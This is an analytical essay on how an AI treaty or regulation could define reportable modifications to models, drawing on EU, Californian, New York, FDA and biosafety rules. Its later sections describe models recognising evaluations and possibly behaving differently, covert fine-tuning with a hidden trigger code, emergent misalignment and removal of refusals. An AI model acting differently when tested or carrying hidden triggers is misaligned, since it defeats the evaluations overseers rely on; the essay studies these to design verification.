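Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring tool can therefore keep adjusting to recruiters' feedback without a new assessment, but according to Schnurr, it must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

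This gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A company could write that it "may retrain the model on additional data to improve performance", then argue that it foresaw almost any fine-tuning run. A treaty should accept a foreseen change only if the filing names the method, the type and amount of data, and the test results the new version must achieve.

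The Act is also weak on gradual change. An earlier draft of the definition, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final text covers only "a change". Schnurr proposes periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he wants regulators to weigh this against the extra work for companies. The proposal is more notable because he generally advises keeping routine updates outside the rule, and his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A treaty needs these reviews as well as their counterpart, adding up compute across runs.

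### California and New York

The American state laws apply directly to the largest models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this duty among those already in effect.

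SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million sets its own criterion for when a modification is big enough to require disclosure, and must explain it in a published safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but don't have to publish their criteria.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the same two duties in nearly the same words. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The states differ in who could define the term later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the California bill would have let the attorney general make rules about the definitions,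 while the final law only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature. New York created an office with rulemaking authority (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so it may be able to define the term without a new law.

The transparency report is of limited use to a verifier. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither law requires the developer to describe the modification or name the version it started from, so a reader could learn that a new version exists without learning what changed.

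The duty also applies only when a developer deploys the model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. A company can modify a model and use it internally without publishing a report. Large developers must separately send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are normally due every three months and are not triggered by a particular modification. An arms-control verifier would care a great deal about internal use, so under a treaty the reporting duty should start when a developer first runs the modified model. The EU does this in effect by including systems that a company puts into service for itself.

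The largest gap is modification by outsiders. Under either law, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that uses 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to remove the refusals from somebody else's frontier model therefore appears to fall outside both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, license or build applications on other people's models. The original developer may have to report a serious incident involving the altered model. But according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), such a report may describe limits on what the developer knows.

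Self-written criteria can have legal force, because both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company publishes a criterion such as "any update that raises the score on our biological-risk test by five points" and then releases such an update without a report, the state has grounds to seek a penalty. A criterion such as "any update we consider significant" would give the state almost nothing to enforce.

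Companies can also rewrite their criteria. Both laws give a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. This timetable appears to let a company loosen its criterion, release a modified model the next day without a report, and publish the looser criterion four weeks later. A treaty could prevent this by letting a new criterion take effect only after the verifier receives it.

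### Keeping the documentation accurate

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the trigger is instead a change to the information in the model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes a commitment to update the documentation "to reflect relevant changes in the information" it contains, including for new versions of the same model. The developer only has to check whether the documentation is still correct, without deciding whether a change is dangerous or substantial.

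Whether a change makes the baseline documentation out of date is easier to check than whether the change is substantial, but the answer depends on what the documentation records. If it records the training data and the compute, new training makes it out of date. If it omits how often the model refuses dangerous requests, a developer could weaken those refusals without making it out of date. A treaty that used this trigger would have to require the baseline documentation to include the test results that the verifier cares about.

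The Code's trigger also works badly when somebody else modifies the model. Orrick reads the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance if the modifier stays below the one-third threshold, although the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider anything. Orrick advises providers to solve this by contract, with reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning.

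That may work for paying customers, but it works less well for open models. A provider loses the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence restricts modification too much, although the guidelines allow some narrow safety restrictions. In any case, a provider can hardly audit thousands of strangers who have downloaded the model, so the duty to report has to fall on whoever makes the change.

### Approving the changes in advance

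The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more disciplined version of the foreseen change. A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device itself. The method has four steps:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It fixes the protocol for developing and testing them, including the results that each new version must achieve.
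3. It assesses the likely effect of the changes, including their risks.
4. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new filing, provided it follows the protocol.

A change outside the plan goes back through the ordinary process. The main difference from "substantial modification" is that the regulator sees the criterion and can reject it before the manufacturer has a finished product to defend.

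Schnurr gives a hypothetical example of how even a good plan can miss a change's effects on other systems. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and two others use its score. One suggests doses of anaesthetic, and the other warns staff when a patient's condition worsens after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system on a larger, more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for the elderly. But "high risk" now refers to a different group of patients. The warning system sets its alarm threshold by that score, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Language models also work as components in larger systems, so a plan's tests should cover the model's main declared uses as well as the model alone.

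For example, a plan might cover a company's monthly fine-tuning of a declared 70-billion-parameter language model on new customer-service conversations. All figures in this example are invented.

| What the plan fixes | Limit | What the verifier would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | One baseline file | Its hash |
| Method | Adapters only | Training code and the adapter file |
| Data | The company's own support conversations, up to 50 million tokens a run | Data records and samples |
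| Number of runs | Twelve, then the plan expires | Training logs |
| Tests | Refuses at least as many of 2,000 dangerous requests as the baseline, less one percentage point | Test records, or a repeat of the test |

At 4N operations per token, the twelve runs together would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one sixtieth of the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. The company would file once instead of twelve times, and the verifier would still know what was happening to the model. If the company added chemistry papers to the data, that change would fall outside the plan and the company would have to report it, however small the run.

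The last row compares each version with the baseline to prevent gradual drift. If each version were compared only with the previous month's, the refusal rate for dangerous requests could fall by 12 percentage points over a year without any version failing a test.

### Pre-approved changes and permitted techniques in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft also uses advance approval, but for changes made during a training run. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the treaty's technical body would approve a set of small modifications to the training procedure beforehand, and the developer would report each one when making it, without needing new approval. The FDA's method, by contrast, requires no new filing for a planned change. Advance approval would be useful because large runs rarely go exactly as planned, and engineers may need to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls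 how much the weights change at each step.

The draft doesn't define "small", but this is less of a problem than it would be under self-assessment, because the technical body decides before the run starts, with access to the full training code and data. It can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The second device is a list of permitted techniques, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against it. The chemical schedules instead list what is controlled, and they missed the Novichok agents. Under the whitelist, developers could not use a new training method until the technical body approved it. This would delay harmless inventions, and either the United States or China could veto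 an addition.

A list of approved techniques can't distinguish a harmless use of a method from a dangerous one. Ordinary fine-tuning would surely be on the list, so inspectors would have to examine the training data to tell whether a particular use was dangerous. A drafter would also have to decide how finely to divide the list. A single entry for "reinforcement learning" would permit methods that nobody has invented yet, but if every variation needed its own entry, developers would constantly be asking for approval.

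Both mechanisms apply only above 10²² FLOP, so neither would cover the small runs that most need a trigger not based on compute. A treaty could require advance approval for declared models at any scale, but inspectors could not attend every run that takes an afternoon, so it would need a method closer to the FDA's.

### Who makes the first judgement

The objection to all these triggers is that they rely on the developer under inspection to judge its own changes. Reporting a change may bring delay, cost and awkward questions, and a developer that decides the change was not substantial avoids all of these unless somebody finds out. Even an honest developer may fail to notice that a change has weakened safeguards. Compute thresholds have less of this problem because the developer only has to calculate whether it has crossed them.

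Defenders of advance plans can reply that a plan replaces much of that judgement with facts a verifier can check. If a company says it did not consider a change substantial, an inspector can disagree but will struggle to prove bad faith. But if the company has filed a plan, the inspector should be able to check from its records whether it used the listed data, stayed within 50 million tokens and passed the listed test. A false record is itself a breach. The plan is also dated, so the company cannot change the criterion after seeing the results.

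This reply is persuasive, provided that the verifier approves the plan and the company keeps records of every attempt. Otherwise the company could simply repeat a test until it passed. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An inspector who saw only the successful attempt would have no reason to doubt it. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and count the failures.

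Plans also require more work up front, because the verifier must review each one before the developer starts, and a rushed reviewer will approve vague wording. Passing the agreed tests shows only that a model met conditions both sides accepted in advance, not that it is safe. That is still far more assurance than either American law provides, and approved plans are the better approach for developers the verifier already knows. They don't address a government that trains a model in secret, or someone who downloads an open model and never files a plan.

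## Writing exemptions whose conditions must all be met

Approved plans help only with developers who file them. For everyone else, the definition itself has to separate routine changes from those a verifier needs to know about, and no single measurable fact about a modified model can do that. A drafter can combine several facts in a conjunctive exemption, as the chemical rules do for some dilute mixtures. For a change that has met a trigger, with conditions C₁ to Cₖ, the rule is:

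exempt, if C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₖ all hold;

reportable, if at least one of them fails.

If an exemption has five conditions, a developer that meets only four must report the change. An inspector who thinks a report is missing has to disprove only one condition and can choose whichever is easiest. Each added condition narrows the exemption and increases the number of reports.

In a trigger, the word "and" has the opposite effect. Compare two rules, in a treaty that otherwise requires a report:

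- Developers must report a change only if it uses listed data and weakens safeguards.
- Developers need not report a change if it uses no listed data and leaves safeguards intact.

Only the second rule requires a report for a change that uses listed data and leaves the safeguards intact. A hurried drafter could miss this difference and treat the two rules as the same.

### What each extra condition costs

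As an invented example, suppose that developers make 10,000 changes to declared models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Each condition is an imperfect test, which a dangerous change passes with probability 0.3 and a harmless one with probability 0.95. If the conditions err independently, a dangerous change passes all k of them with probability 0.3ᵏ and a harmless one with probability 0.95ᵏ.

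| Number of conditions | Dangerous changes exempt | Harmless changes reportable | Extra harmless reports per extra dangerous change caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 499 | 36 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 973 | 113 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1,423 | 357 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1,851 | 1,132 |

With three conditions, the verifier receives about 1,440 reports instead of 10,000 and can expect to miss about one dangerous change every two years. The chance of missing at least one in a given year is 42 per cent. The last column roughly triples with each new condition, so a drafter should probably stop at three or four.

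Assuming the conditions are independent is optimistic, though. If any dangerous change that passes the first also passes the other two, the exemption lets through 6 dangerous changes, as many as a single condition would. This could easily happen, for example, if an inspector checks all three conditions against the developer's own training log, because a false log can make a dangerous change appear to meet all three.

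A developer that wants to hide a dangerous change can also read the exemption and design the change to fit it. If 5 of the 20 dangerous changes come from such developers and pass every condition, the expected number of exempted dangerous changes rises from 0.54 to 5.4. The conditions should therefore rely on different kinds of evidence, such as chip records, training data and the model's answers, so that a developer has to falsify all of them consistently to cheat.

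The same three tests perform very differently if a change is reportable only when it fails all three. If the tests err independently, the verifier receives about eight reports a year. Seven of them concern dangerous changes, but the other 13 dangerous changes go unreported.

### A trigger with three criteria

American policy on dual-use research, meaning research that someone could misuse to cause harm, contains a trigger of this kind. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* adapts the government's 2024 guidance, under which research falls into Category 1 only if it meets three criteria:

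1. It involves a listed agent or toxin.
2. It produces at least one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, or someone can reasonably anticipate that it will.
3. The research institution or the federal funding agency judges that others could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

The first criterion can be checked by observation, but the second is a forecast until the results arrive, and most of its nine outcomes concern how dangerous the organism becomes. The third is a judgement about harm, which the institution doing the research can make. The criteria would allow a laboratory to make a listed pathogen more virulent and still fall outside Category 1, because the assessors saw no significant threat. They would have trouble defending that conclusion to an agency that funds the work. A verifier has no such funding leverage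 over a foreign government, which could keep any modification outside a treaty with similar criteria by judging that it posed no significant threat.

A May 2025 executive order called for this policy to be revised or replaced. The criteria are still a useful example of drafting, but anyone citing them should check which text now applies.

### Exemptions in laboratory biology

Three sets of biological rules contain exemptions that a drafter can break down into separate conditions. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs work with genetically modified microbes in closed facilities. The American "select agent" rules, part of which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overlap select agents and toxins*, cover pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cover research with recombinant DNA,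 which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. The comparisons with fine-tuning are again inferences.

| Exemption | Condition | Kind | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: self-cloning | DNA taken from a microbe goes back, if at all, into the same species or a close relative that exchanges genes with it naturally | Observable | The laboratory |
| EU: self-cloning | The work uses no other recombinant DNA or modified microbes, apart from products of the excluded techniques | Observable | The laboratory |
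| EU: self-cloning | The result is unlikely to cause disease | Harm-based | The laboratory |
| EU: list of safe microbes | Precise identity of the strain and its modification | Observable | The Commission, with a committee |
| EU: list of safe microbes | No disease, and no harm if the microbe escapes or its new genes spread | Harm-based | The Commission, with a committee |
| US: inactivated agents | A validated inactivation procedure and a test that nothing survived | Observable | The laboratory |
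| US: weakened strains | No severe threat to public health and safety | Harm-based | The federal government |
| US: keeping that exclusion | No manipulation that restores or enhances virulence | Harm-based | The laboratory, at first |
| NIH: exempt classes | The class of experiment poses no significant risk | Harm-based | The NIH director |
| NIH: exempt classes | The experiment belongs to the class | Observable | The laboratory |

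The European self-cloning exclusion takes the work outside the directive altogether, so a laboratory that thinks it qualifies does not have to notify anyone. Its harm-based condition is tolerable partly because it requires a judgement that harm is "unlikely" rather than proof. Microbiologists also already know a great deal about which species cause disease, whereas nobody has comparable experience with modified AI models.

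The European list of safe microbes has a much stricter standard. Before a type of microbe can join, "it must be proved" that it meets every criterion, including that it would have no immediate or delayed adverse effects on the environment if it escaped. No finite set of experiments can fully prove that. The list was empty when the EU adopted the directive.

Even the observable conditions have been hard to apply. In the European Commission's *The experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023), Finland complained that the directive's definitions were out of date and that laboratories and officials were sometimes unsure whether the law required a notification. In the next report of the same title (2026), seven countries described difficulties of interpretation, with self-cloning among the causes. Another exclusion is the single word "mutagenesis", which probably seemed clear enough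 in the 1990s. Newer gene-editing methods have made its scope uncertain, and authorities in different German states have sometimes interpreted it differently. "Adapter" and "fine-tuning" could become unclear in the same way, so a treaty needs a procedure for updating its technical terms.

Finland also raised the case of a modified microbe that is genetically identical to a wild one, so nobody could tell from the microbe itself which technique produced it. An AI exemption that depends on the training method may have a similar weakness, since a developer can merge an adapter into the original weights and describe the result however it likes.

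### How American regulators clear a weakened pathogen

The select agent rules handle harm in two ways. For some toxins, the government uses a weight limit instead of a judgment about harm. *The development and use of decision support framework* describes how researchers used modelling to help set the amounts below which a laboratory need not register. For example, the limit for one scientist is 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. To establish that it is under the limit, a laboratory only needs to weigh its toxins and keep an honest inventory.

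Weakened strains of pathogens have no such measure, so a laboratory must apply to have one excluded. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a weakened strain stays under the rules unless the programme has determined that it poses no severe threat. A committee of experts from several federal agencies reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, in *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, counted 79 requests for strains and toxins between 2003 and 2017. The programme granted 60 and refused 19, most often because there was too little data on how weak the strain or toxin was.

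The evidence is mostly experimental. In one application for a weakened plague strain, all the infected mice survived doses thousands of times larger than the dose of the ordinary strain that kills half of mice. Applicants can also compare their strain with one that the government has already excluded. *Modern Development and Production of a New Live Attenuated Bacterial Vaccine* describes how researchers compared a tularaemia vaccine with an older, excluded vaccine strain. According to the Federal Register, the government excluded another vaccine strain, for Argentine haemorrhagic fever, because of its history of safe use among farm workers.

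This is good evidence that a harm-based condition can work when an outside body decides and can demand experiments. But the programme received only about five requests a year (79 in 15 years), and an AI verifier might face thousands. The verifier could save some work by clearing a type of change once. In 2017, 13 of the 15 requests concerned the same gene deletion in related bacteria, and the programme approved them all. It is much less certain that the same fine-tuning recipe would have equally consistent effects on different models.

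A laboratory loses the exclusion if it manipulates the strain in any way that "restores or enhances its virulence". The government therefore examines the strain carefully before excluding it, but relies on the laboratory to notice when the rules apply again. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* adds a more concrete test, the reintroduction of factors associated with virulence, which a laboratory can apply before it starts an experiment.

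### Deciding about harm once, for a whole class

The NIH guidelines divide the work more clearly. One exemption covers experiments that pose no significant risk to health or the environment, according to a summary by the university MTSU (2026). Like the EPA with polymers, the NIH director makes that judgement for whole classes, after expert advice and public comment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Experiments exempt from the NIH Guidelines* stresses that scientists and their local safety committees cannot add classes themselves.

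Whether a laboratory's work is exempt is a question of fact. One exempt class covers certain molecules that contain less than half the genome of a virus that infects eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), provided the molecules stay in cell cultures. Another covers work with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, except in the cases listed in NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*.

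A separate NIH exemption covers species that exchange DNA naturally, which is also one of the conditions in the European self-cloning rule. Under *Appendix A. Exemptions Under Section III-F-5*, from an archived edition of the NIH guidelines, the director keeps a list of such species. American laboratories can therefore check the list, whereas European ones have to decide for themselves whether two species are close enough. An AI treaty should follow the American approach where it can, by having the verifier keep lists of permitted data, methods or tests.

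### A condition that nobody can check

Suppose a treaty exempts a change only if, among other things, it "does not make the model more dangerous", but neither the developer nor the verifier can tell whether a change meets this condition. The condition's effect then depends entirely on who has to prove that it is met.

If the developer must prove a condition that can be neither proved nor disproved, no change qualifies for the exemption, and all 10,000 changes in the example are reportable regardless of the other conditions. If the developer only has to assert that the condition is met, any developer that wants the exemption will do so, and the exemption will cover exactly the changes that meet the other conditions. Replacing the third condition in the example with one of this kind leaves 1.8 dangerous changes exempt and 973 harmless ones reportable, the same as with only two conditions. Requiring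 the verifier to disprove the developer's claim has the same effect as accepting it, because the verifier can't disprove it.

If a rule requires a change to be reported only when several conditions are all met, the burden of proof is the reverse of that for an exemption. If the verifier must prove a condition that can't be checked, no change is ever reportable. If the verifier's suspicion is enough, that condition has no effect, and the remaining ones determine whether the change must be reported.

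A signed statement has some value, because the developer risks a penalty if it is false. An honest developer that knows its change is dangerous would report it. The statement also helps if an inspector later finds an internal test that the developer ignored. But in that case the useful condition is about the test, so the treaty should exempt a change only if the developer ran the listed tests and none showed a decline. Without a duty to run them, developers would again have a reason not to look for a decline.

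The treaty could instead require "reasonable grounds" to believe that the change is harmless. This works if there is some evidence to weigh, such as a laboratory's report of how many mice survived. The condition is then an imperfect test like those in the numerical example, and its value depends on how often dangerous changes pass. If the condition can't be checked, requiring "reasonable grounds" makes the developer's statement longer but no easier to verify.

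The select agent programme avoids the problem by making exemption depend on a written decision. An inspector can easily check whether the decision exists. A committee still has to answer the hard question, but it has no stake in the answer and can refuse an exemption for lack of evidence. A treaty could do the same for a few important models. For routine fine-tuning, it needs conditions that developers and inspectors can settle without a committee.

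### Candidate conditions for fine-tuning

Five conditions come up naturally for AI. Each can be vague or testable, depending on the wording.

| Subject | Wording to avoid | Wording a verifier could test |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | Only a small amount of further training | Less than 10²¹ FLOP in total since the baseline |
| Data | No dangerous data | Only data from classes on an annexed list |
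| Tools and modalities | No significant new functions | The same tools and the same types of input and output as in the baseline's declaration |
| Safeguards | Safeguards remain effective | The filters on file still run, and the model refuses a stated share of a fixed set of requests |
| Test suite | No worse on safety tests | Stated scores on named tests, within a stated number of attempts |

A limit on cumulative compute is easy to check but would let through almost every small, dangerous change. It is still worth including because it caps how much training a developer can do under the exemption if the other conditions fail.

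Data is more directly connected to what a model learns. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. After researchers fine-tuned the model on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

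Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five tiers, the lowest of which would contain most biological data and carry no restrictions. They define the tiers by potential harm, based on what an AI system can reasonably be expected to learn from the data. But they also give examples for each tier, such as genome sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and a biologist could recognise most of these in a dataset. A treaty should list these data types in its annex and leave the harm-based definitions to the experts who revise the annex. Similarly, the NIH director decides about risk, and laboratories work from the resulting classes.

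Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are preliminary. Some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread or survive, without the laboratory measurements in the higher tiers, so a model might learn a more dangerous skill from low-tier data than expected. The scheme also covers only pathogens, so a drafter would need separate lists for other subjects. No list of dangerous topics would catch ordinary conversations that happen to weaken a model's refusals. An annex that lists permitted classes of data is therefore safer than one that lists forbidden classes, because data that nobody thought about would be reportable. The inspector would still need access to the data, or at least a sample the developer could not choose.

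The condition on tools and modalities is easy to state, but developers can easily get around it. A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound. An inspector can compare the modified model's settings with the baseline's declaration, but the developer can connect a new tool the next day without training anything. If the baseline could already run computer code, the list of tools means little, because code can call other tools. The list of modalities is also unreliable, since a text-only model can still read a DNA sequence as a string of letters. The condition would mainly catch developers who openly extend a model, for example by training it to interpret laboratory images. A verifier would want to know about those changes, so the condition is worth including, but verifiers should not rely on it heavily.

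"Retained safeguards" can refer to what the developer did or to how the model behaves, and experiments by Qi and colleagues show that one can hold without the other. Filters outside the model can be observed, but they protect nobody once someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. The part of the condition that concerns the model itself has to be stated as a test result, which makes it part of the test-suite condition.

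A fixed test suite is observable if the treaty specifies the questions, the scoring and the settings, so that two parties can repeat the test and get about the same result. The words "about the same" matter. Take the test from the earlier example of an approved plan, in which a new version may refuse at most one percentage point fewer of 2,000 dangerous requests than the baseline. Suppose both versions truly refuse 95 per cent, and each takes the test once. The standard error of the difference is at most

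√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.69 percentage points,

so an unchanged model could fail by chance up to about 7 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of requests would halve the error and almost eliminate these false alarms.

Publishing the questions also lets a developer train the model to pass them. But if the verifier keeps the questions secret, developers cannot check for themselves whether a change is exempt. A reasonable compromise is for the verifier to publish a practice set of the same kind and difficulty, and run the secret set on request.

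The data and test conditions may also fail together. In the covert fine-tuning that Halawi and colleagues demonstrated, each training example looked innocent and the model behaved normally unless the user wrote in a code it had learned. Neither inspecting the data nor questioning the model would have caught it. If a developer is willing to do this, the estimate of 0.54 missed changes in the independent column is far too low, and only the limit on compute, of the five conditions, still constrains the developer.

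### What an exempt developer still owes

Developers can be exempt from reporting a change and still be required to keep records of it. Under the European Union directive, a laboratory that has notified its premises can start further work in the lowest risk class without notifying anyone again, but it must keep its risk assessment and produce it on request. Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines* goes further and requires scientists to register even exempt experiments with the university's safety committee. An AI developer could keep a short file for each exempt change, with the parent model's hash, the compute total, the data classes and every test result. The training software would supply most of this.

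The directive also requires a laboratory that is unsure which risk class applies to use the stricter protection, unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies less. A treaty could similarly require a report whenever a developer cannot tell whether a condition holds. That would be harsh if the consequence were a ban, but reporting is a relatively small burden for an honest developer.

Finally, the exemption should apply to one version of a model and lapse once anyone trains that version further. Under the American rule for weakened pathogens, an exemption ends only when a manipulation restores virulence, which somebody has to notice. Further training is easier to detect because it leaves records and changes the model's hash. The developer can then test the new version against the same conditions.

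## Why a condition of no added harm cannot be verified for a learned system

Exempting changes that do "not make the model more dangerous" would fit a treaty's purpose better than any limit on compute or data, but nobody can currently check whether a change to a language model meets that condition. A condition that can't be checked blocks the exemption completely if the developer bears the burden of proof, and adds nothing to it if the inspector does. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so an inspector can't learn it by reading the code and has to experiment.

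### The claim written out

Call the baseline model M₀ and the changed model M₁. Let x be an input and e a way of drawing out a model's abilities, which researchers call an elicitation method. It might be a carefully worded prompt, a hundred attempts at the same question, or access to tools. Let h(M, x, e) be the probability that model M, used in this way, produces something that would help a person cause serious harm. The condition is then

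h(M₁, x, e) ≤ h(M₀, x, e), for every input x and every reasonable method e.

Almost no useful change meets the condition if it is taken literally. Suppose a developer teaches a model Icelandic. The baseline could not understand a dangerous question in Icelandic and the new version can, so h has risen for that question, even though the user could always have asked it in English.

A weaker version compares only the worst cases: the highest value of h for M₁ must not exceed the highest value for M₀. The Icelandic model probably passes, but so does a model that gives any casual user an answer that an expert could already extract from the baseline with a week's work. The word "reasonable" causes a similar problem. If it covers cheap fine-tuning, then removing a model's refusals counts as adding no harm, because anyone with the weights could already have done it. If it doesn't, the condition leaves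 out one of the first things an attacker would try.

Either way, the claim is about every input. One harmful answer can refute it if the baseline doesn't give the same answer as readily, but harmless answers can't prove it, however many there are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), the usual explanation is that the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

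### What 3,000 clean trials establish

A verifier might settle for the weaker claim that harmful outputs are rare. If each of n independent trials produces one with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1 per cent. A popular model might answer a billion requests, so it could fail anywhere from zero to about a million times.

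| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The testing in the last row is physically possible. A thousand copies of the model, each answering one question a second, would finish in 35 days. But the verifier would need to repeat this for every changed version, and some of those changes took an afternoon to make.

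Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose the baseline fails once in a million uses and the changed model once in 10,000. Over a billion uses, the change raises the expected number of failures from 1,000 to 100,000. Yet if the verifier runs 3,000 trials on each model, there is a 74 per cent chance that neither model fails.

These figures also depend on someone being able to recognise a harmful output. Most studies use another language model as the judge. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), two such judges scored the same 100 answers and agreed only moderately, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

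Two further assumptions matter more: that the test inputs resemble real use, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in real use. A malicious user breaks the first assumption by trying different prompts until one works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against that user.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

The second assumption seemed safe when models could not tell a test from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose.

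Later models have become better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked two models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which the models mentioned unprompted that they were in a test fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. An inspector who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

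Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read the internal activations of six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is modest, and the classifier may partly have detected differences in style. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos Preview model, reports that in about 29 per cent of test transcripts, the model's internals suggested it had considered that it might be in a test.

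Whether recognising a test changes behaviour is less clear. Anthropic found "concerning hints" of it in Opus 4.8 but only modest effects on what the model did. The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but other effects were limited. Anthropic also suggested an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse.

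Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised 45.5 per cent of 3,000 tests at random, the other 1,635 would still count as evidence, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would rise only from 0.1 to 0.18 per cent, which a verifier could accept. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a blunt question about growing a dangerous pathogen looks much more like a test than a question about tax does. If the model recognises every pathogen question in the tests, they provide no evidence of how it would answer one from a real user.

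### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

Conditions about data assume that training on one subject mainly affects behaviour on that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an exception that researchers now call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity.

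The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The size of the main effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing the answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

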